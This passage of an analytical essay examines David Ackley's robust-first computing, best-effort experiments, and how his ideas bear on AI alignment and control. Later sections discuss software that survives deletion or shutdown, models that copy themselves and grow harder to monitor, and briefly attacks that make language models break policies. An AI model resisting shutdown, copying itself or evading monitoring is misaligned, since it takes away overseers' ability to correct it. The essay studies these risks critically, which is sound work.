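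Progress since then is hard to see. His most recent listed paper, "Dialogues on Natural Code", dates from 2024, and there are no known announcements about the T2 tiles from 2025 or 2026. In August 2026 *Trust, but Verify* still described his work as "particularly ambitious, and outspoken", but its own experiments used other people's hardware.

### Best-effort computing on conventional hardware

Those experiments continue work that Matthew Moreno and Charles Ofria published in 2022. Many supercomputer programs proceed in rounds. No processor may start the next round until all of them have finished and every message has arrived, so the slowest one holds up the rest. Moreno and Ofria instead let each processor carry on with whatever messages have reached it, even though some may arrive late or never.

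The 2026 paper compares the two approaches on up to 64 processes, each on its own machine in a conventional cluster. One test simulates the evolution of digital cells, with 3,600 cells per process. The other is a graph-colouring puzzle with 2,048 points per process, in which each point keeps changing colour at random as long as it matches a neighbour. The researchers ran each test ten times.

| Result at 64 processes | Synchronised | Best-effort |
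|---|---|---|
| Evolution: speed per process, relative to one process | 47% | 92% |
| Colouring: loss of speed per process | 95% | 36% |
| Colouring: growth in solution error | 4.5 times | 1.3 times |

At that size, best-effort computing ran the evolution test 2.1 times as fast and the colouring test 12.5 times as fast. This fits poorly with Ackley's slogan that efficiency and robustness are "mortal enemies", because the less strict method was also faster. But it supports his argument about scale, since the slowdown from keeping all the processes synchronized grew with their number.

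In a run with 256 processes, one faulty machine made the worst delays and message losses far worse, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Typical performance across the cluster hardly changed, though. The 2022 paper had already reported a faulty machine, the same numbers of processes and the same 92%, so these experiments look like the earlier ones written up again and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

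The newer evidence comes from the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a giant chip made for AI and already sold commercially. Like Ackley's grid, it links each core directly only to its neighbours. It has 883,350 cores, each with 48 kilobytes of memory. The researchers used it to simulate 226.1 million digital organisms for 5 million generations in about ten minutes, sampling their genomes along the way. After 26 February 2026, part of one row of the chip began to corrupt outgoing data. About 5% of the 32-bit words from that area contained errors, which damaged 0.03% of the genomes collected. The researchers could exclude the bad data, and they kept using the chip for its remaining two months in service.

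None of these experiments required giving up hardware determinism. On the cluster, messages could be late or missing, but those that arrived were intact. On the Cerebras chip, checks confirmed that the fault affected only the exported data, not the simulation. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for asynchronous, local computing than for software that tolerates wrong arithmetic.

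Best-effort runs also have drawbacks. They are not exactly repeatable, and they can be biased in ways that are hard to notice. On the Cerebras chip, the researchers were surprised to find that family lines tended to travel from the bottom to the top, apparently because slightly more organisms migrated in that direction. They noticed this only because they checked the family trees. They think best-effort methods suit evolution and stochastic gradient descent (the usual way of training neural networks), which can tolerate some noise, but that some fields, such as those with strict regulations, still need exact machines.

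### Who makes each program reliable?

A reader in the *A pretty radical take on the future of programming* discussion raised a more practical worry. The reader thought that having to defend against errors in software might make systems more secure, but objected that every programmer would have to rewrite security and reliability features for every project instead of relying on components that have matured over years of use.

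Ackley replied that the machine's "laws of physics", which include the code for each type of atom, are separate from the programs people build with them. Experts would vet the laws, change them rarely and eventually build them into the hardware. Most programmers would combine existing atoms into new structures, as a chemist makes new molecules from known elements. In his statement on the 2016 paper, Ackley also mentions libraries of reusable best-effort components. So programmers wouldn't have to start from nothing, but they would still have to decide how their structures should recover from damage.

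His reply on security depends on the same distinction. T2 tiles connect to each other's grids only if they use the same laws, so a Fork Bomb can't arrive from a neighbouring tile unless it was already possible locally. He protects updates to the laws with conventional cryptography. For trouble that starts inside the grid, another reader recalled a video in which a defender that copies itself faster beats a self-copying program. That reader saw no way to guarantee that the defender would always be faster.

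This arrangement brings back the weakness of identical computers, which Ackley and Forrest had tried to remove by making copies of software differ. A flaw in one type of atom exists on every connected tile. Locality may slow the spread of damage, but it doesn't remove the flaw from the other tiles. In his reply, Ackley doesn't explain how tiles that must share the same laws could differ.

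## From fragile computers to unsafe AI

Ackley has written at length about fragile computers but very little about AI safety, so readers have to piece together part of his argument from one answer in a 2016 paper, a list of podcast topics and a few pages of fiction. His argument is about the machinery that AI runs on. Most alignment researchers, who try to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, take that machinery for granted.

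### What Ackley has said about AI

Near the end of the 2016 paper, which is written as questions and answers, an imaginary questioner asks Ackley how all this affects AI. He replies that traditional computing builds things once and relies on them staying intact, while robust-first software keeps rebuilding itself. He then brings up an old quarrel among AI researchers between the "neats", who want clean methods with provable properties, and the "scruffies", who will combine whatever works. He says deterministic hardware has given the neats an advantage, and it is time they worked without it.

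This is advice on how to build AI, and it doesn't mention goals, misuse or catastrophe. It has also aged oddly, because today's neural networks are very scruffy software, yet they have flourished on the deterministic computers that the neats prefer.

The podcast, Computing Up, comes closer to discussing AI safety. AI risks came up in a September 2023 episode with Jonathan Frankle, then the new chief scientist for neural networks at the software company Databricks, and in *Oren Etzioni All Over* (2023), with the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI. In December 2023, Rich Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training by reward), talked about what the Play Podcasts listing calls "a hopeful view of AI". None of these episode descriptions includes Ackley's own position.

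The most suggestive episode is "Agency IoT Loyalty", a July 2022 conversation between Ackley and Littman with no guest. They asked whether agency is a zero-sum game, why internet-connected household devices are so bad, and how to turn computing away from centralisation. They illustrated the episode with Ackley's own lamp controller working without internet access. That October they talked with the novelist John Twelve Hawks about AI risks and technological centralisation. Ackley may therefore see AI risk largely as a question of who controls the machines, though a list of topics is weak evidence for that.

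A July 2023 episode mentions his essay "Companionate Caring", but its description gives only the title and calls it his "foray into publishing". It would be misleading to quote the June listing's remark that he "wants to blame everything on AI", because he was explaining why the podcast had gone quiet.

Ackley compares AI with other dangers most directly in the 2018 story. Mannon recalls that people in the 2010s worried about a "super genius AI" wiping out humanity, and adds that by 2025 "we'd be lucky to get that far". The cars that kill hundreds of football fans have only level 2 automation, which needs a human driver to supervise. The attackers needed patience and software updates sent over the air.

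Electricity meters are even simpler. In one scenario, malware activates in a household meter in New Jersey and switches a heat pump on and off four times a minute. This sends small pulses along the power line, and other hacked meters nearby detect them and start doing the same. Within hours, over a hundred million people have no power and the American president has declared war on whoever was responsible.

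The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, makes a similar point without fiction. He worries about driverless cars, but says that most of their risks already exist in internet-connected cars with drivers. He also expects people to see new security risks coming long before the most dangerous machines arrive. The dates in Ackley's story have passed without either disaster, while AI has become far more capable. Because the story isn't a forecast, its order of events isn't evidence that ordinary computers are the more urgent danger.

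### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Computers built for correctness and efficiency alone are fragile and very hard to secure. (Ackley states this under his own name.)
2. People are giving these computers more responsibility in the real world, so the danger is growing. (He states this too, in his statement on the 2016 paper.)
3. Attackers or faults could cause a catastrophe through such machines without any advanced AI. (Only Mannon says this.)
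4. AI systems run on the same kind of computer and inherit its weaknesses. (Reconstructed.)
5. The more an AI system can do, the more damage follows when somebody hijacks it or a fault corrupts it. (Reconstructed, from Mannon's idea of leverage.)
6. Good goals don't protect a system if an attacker or a fault can change the software that holds them. (Reconstructed.)
7. AI systems with serious responsibilities should therefore run on robust-first machinery. (Reconstructed. The nearest statement is Mannon's rule that best effort is for "systems with big responsibilities" and determinism for "tools with small consequences".)

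The point about good goals is the most useful addition to the AI debate. In the story, the attackers replace the cars' software through the update system. Even if engineers had spent years making the original software safe around pedestrians, their work would have made no difference after the replacement. The same is true of an AI model if an intruder can alter its weights, the numbers set during training, so alignment depends partly on security.

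Ackley's premises show that AI needs more secure machinery, but not that this machinery must be robust-first. Robust-first computing is one candidate, but developers could also use memory-safe languages, machine-checked proofs and stricter limits on updates, all on ordinary hardware. To justify robust-first computing in particular, Ackley would have to show that these measures fail as machines grow. His scaling argument shows this for undetected hardware errors, but much less clearly for deliberate attacks.

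### Loyalty through shared fate

Ackley's model of a trustworthy machine is the microcomputome, the set of computers a person carries. Mannon explains that the body's helpful microbes are loyal because they die if the person dies. The computers should depend on their owner in the same way. They should also be small and close at hand, and the owner should know their abilities and limits intimately.

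Two invented products illustrate this. Baby Dooper is a plastic toy from 2032 that fits in a child's hand. The child rocks it to show approval and shakes it to show disapproval, and it gradually learns patterns and sounds that the two work out together. After a week or two, it can tell the child's handling from anyone else's. If a brother picks it up, it flashes, then wails, then goes dark. It has no central processor, permanent storage or power switch. If the child lets the battery run down, the toy loses everything it has learned, and the manufacturer refuses to add a backup.

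Skini, launched in 2035, is a gold pendant for adults that works on the same principle. Owners usually have to wear and play with it for at least a week before it offers to store a password. Each owner develops different gestures for reaching its functions, so no manual could tell a thief how to use it. Skini can filter messages and operate a phone, but its makers promise that it "will never trust one, let alone be one".

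The pendant uses its shared history with its wearer in place of a password. This is attractive because a habit of moving together is much harder to copy than a password is to steal. But a pendant could identify its wearer perfectly and still act against the wearer's interests, for example by sending every message to its manufacturer.

Shared fate is supposed to close that gap, but the biological comparison shows where it might not. A microbe benefits from keeping its host alive only while it has no easy way to reach another, so germs that spread quickly can kill their hosts and still thrive. Software spreads even more easily because copying it takes almost no effort. A large AI model is an extreme case, because the same weights serve millions of people and survive the death of any one of them. Ackley's toy avoids this by having no backup, but even in the story researchers soon clone one through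 a debugging connection on its chips. Designers would have to make copying difficult on purpose, which would be hard to reconcile with his plan for software that copies itself to survive damage.

Mannon also admits a commercial difficulty. The maker of a device that serves only its owner can't earn money from the owner's data, so the device costs more and is less profitable.

Emmett Shear, the former interim head of OpenAI who now runs the alignment company Softmax, has proposed something comparable (Complex Systems, *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*). He thinks that safety based on "systems of control" is fundamentally flawed, and wants AI systems to develop real care for their local communities, which he calls organic alignment. Shear and Ackley both borrow from biology and start at the local level, but Shear wants to change what an AI system cares about, while Ackley mostly wants to change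 what it is made of and whom it depends on.

### How this differs from alignment work

Ackley worries about AI systems whose goals may be fine until a part fails or an attacker breaks in, whereas most alignment researchers worry about systems that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goal.

The two concerns share the word "robustness". Jiaming Ji and colleagues' survey of alignment research, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in April 2026, lists robustness as one of four aims, along with interpretability, controllability and ethicality. In the survey, robustness means that a system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. Kolter (2025), in *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, discusses attackers who get language models to break their developers' policies. Self-repairing tiles would not stop such an attacker, who can just type a cleverly worded request.

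Ackley and alignment researchers also disagree about what counts as safe. Alignment researchers consider a system safe if it does what people intend, while Ackley's standard is closer to limiting damage, with the system still doing something sensible when parts of it fail. His approach contrasts most sharply with Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that pursues mathematical assurance. Its researchers want to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A checker would then verify a proof that, according to the model, the AI system's actions stay within those limits.

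The programme's stated aim is a numerical guarantee like those expected of nuclear power stations and passenger aircraft, which means a low probability of disaster rather than perfection. Ackley relies on statistical reasoning himself and could accept that much, even though the programme's approach looks like the pursuit of correctness he has spent years attacking. Both sides are also prepared to give up some speed for safety. Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025), an interview with the programme's director at the time, has a segment on the loss of performance in verified AI.

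Ackley and Dalrymple differ mainly over hardware. Dalrymple also discusses building safety into the computer itself, but proofs about software, like those for the 123 libraries, depend on deterministic hardware, which Ackley wants to give up.

Dalrymple, a leading advocate of proof, has since put more weight on what AI systems value, which takes him further from Ackley's concern with machinery. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he describes himself as having once been "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". He has left the director's post, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, lower than before, and has turned to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. He now hopes for coalitions of aligned AI systems.

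The third and most political difference is who controls the AI. Alignment researchers usually assume that a developer, perhaps answerable to a regulator, decides how a model should behave and keeps the ability to correct it. Ackley would give that power to the owner. This protects owners from companies and governments that might turn a device against them, but it doesn't protect anyone else from the owner, since a pendant that is completely loyal to a swindler will help with the swindle.

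Mannon's answer is liability. After the war in the story, shops sell general-purpose computers as power tools, and buyers accept more of the legal risk. If a computer causes harm, investigators ask who put it on the network and who "connected it to the chainsaw". That would be reasonable for a chainsaw, but it is much less reassuring for an AI system that could cause more harm than any owner could pay for.

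Decentralised hardware also seems unlikely to keep power decentralised. Hurst, who is sympathetic to the tile project, recalls that people expected the early web to have no centre and no masters, but that a few large companies came to dominate it. He fears that these companies would absorb or copy Ackley's design. Ackley seems to have foreseen this. In his own story, the big AI companies and Skini's manufacturer have bought up most of the best tiles.

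### A robust machine with a bad goal

The three objections that follow are analysis, not published criticism of Ackley, and so are the replies unless they carry his name or Mannon's.

A machine can survive every fault and attack and still do something terrible. Cancer is a biological example, since a tumour is living tissue that maintains itself very well. Robustness could even increase the harm, because crashes and errors sometimes stop a harmful process by accident.

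Best-effort programming still requires someone to choose the goals. Mannon says programmers should replace long chains of exact steps with "a set of broad goals" and let many small agents make things better, but someone has to define "better", and many alignment problems begin with a vague definition. Baby Dooper is a mild example. The child trains it with approval and disapproval, much as developers train AI models on human ratings, and Mannon says part of the fun is never knowing exactly what it will learn. After years with the same devoted owner, the oldest surviving Baby Dooper still writes "ECS" when he wants "EGS", because it avoids crossing the G.

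Nobody would mind that in a toy, but with more capable systems it matters whether people can notice such a difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models are making this more difficult. Hardware faults don't explain that trend, so more robust hardware wouldn't reverse it.

The best reply is that Ackley's argument is about a necessary condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that bad goals would cause a disaster in 2% of cases, and that broken or hijacked machinery would do so in 1%, independently. The combined risk is

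1 − (0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 3%

Perfect machinery would reduce it to 2% and perfect goals would reduce it to 1%, so both are worth having. A defender could add that a small machine with a bad goal can't do much, and that an owner who handles it every day will soon notice. That is a good defence of the pendant, but it hardly applies to a model that runs in data centres and works for millions of strangers, and those are the systems that alignment researchers worry about most.

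### Software that is hard to stop

The second objection is that robustness, Ackley's main selling point, could also make software dangerous. In the 2016 paper, he hopes for software that heals, reproduces and will "spontaneously colonize new hardware", on a machine with no global reset. AI developers test whether their models can copy themselves to other computers because they regard that ability as dangerous. Software that survives an attacker's attempt to delete it may also survive its owner's attempt.

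The hacked meters are an example of a decentralised disaster that central control could have stopped. They have no leader, they spread by reacting to their neighbours, and once active they ignore the electricity company's commands. Mannon mentions that one central broadcast, setting the remaining meters' clocks wrong by thirty seconds, would have stopped the spread, but he dismisses this as the kind of narrow cleverness that people no longer wanted after the war.

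Ackley's reply is a code of conduct for software. Mannon presents it partly as a response to the unlimited growth of Demon Horde Sort's edges. Programs should grow only into empty sites and control their own size. They should "die cleanly" if they are too damaged to repair themselves safely. They should also shut down when they receive a standard signal, as body cells do in apoptosis, the orderly death that clears away unwanted cells.

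These rules would prevent many accidents. A healthy program would not overwrite its neighbours, and a broken one would remove itself before it did harm. But the programs have to apply the rules to themselves, and a corrupted or hostile program is the least likely to do so. Similarly, cancer cells often stop responding to the signals for apoptosis. Growing only into empty space is also a weak limit if there is plenty of it.

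A stronger version would put the rules into the tiles' shared "laws of physics", so that no program could break them. These laws would have to be stricter than the present ones, which allow a Fork Bomb to copy itself over anything. This would also bring back a central authority, since someone has to write the laws.

The story's more convincing safeguards are mechanical. After the massacre, driverless cars get a physical cut-out that stops them when they hit something and that only a person can reset. New devices can't change their software until the owner does something physical to allow it. Ordinary computers could have both now.

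### Neural networks already tolerate noise

The Boltzmann machine, with its random units, ran in simulation on ordinary computers, and modern neural networks also tolerate a lot of disorder. Engineers train them on randomly chosen batches of data, sometimes switch off random units during training, and often round the finished weights to much lower precision with little loss of quality. All of this happens on deterministic hardware. So software seems able to degrade gracefully, as Ackley wants every level of a computer to do, without a new kind of hardware.

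In the Santa Fe abstract, Ackley proposes renegotiating "all four design decisions at once", including determinism. Judging by neural networks, designers can gain some of the benefit without changing any of the four.

His best reply would be that the tolerance is shallow. Mannon makes a related complaint about approximate computing, a field that saves energy by accepting small errors. He says researchers there might let random bits flip only in certain numbers, and only in the mantissa, which holds a number's digits. The exponent, which sets the number's size, had to stay correct. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the mantissa changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006, while flipping the first bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. One weight of that size could ruin a network's output.

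Random noise will rarely hit the most damaging bit, but an attacker would aim for it. The software around the network is even more fragile. A model that tolerates rounded weights still depends on ordinary code to load those weights, pass it the right request and decide who may give it instructions, and one wrong value there can give an attacker control of the whole system.

The reply shows that a noise-tolerant model is not a robust system, but it doesn't show that Ackley's grid of tiles is the remedy. AI companies could try a modest form of robust-first computing on the computers they already use, by checking for absurdly large weights, keeping spare copies and comparing them regularly.
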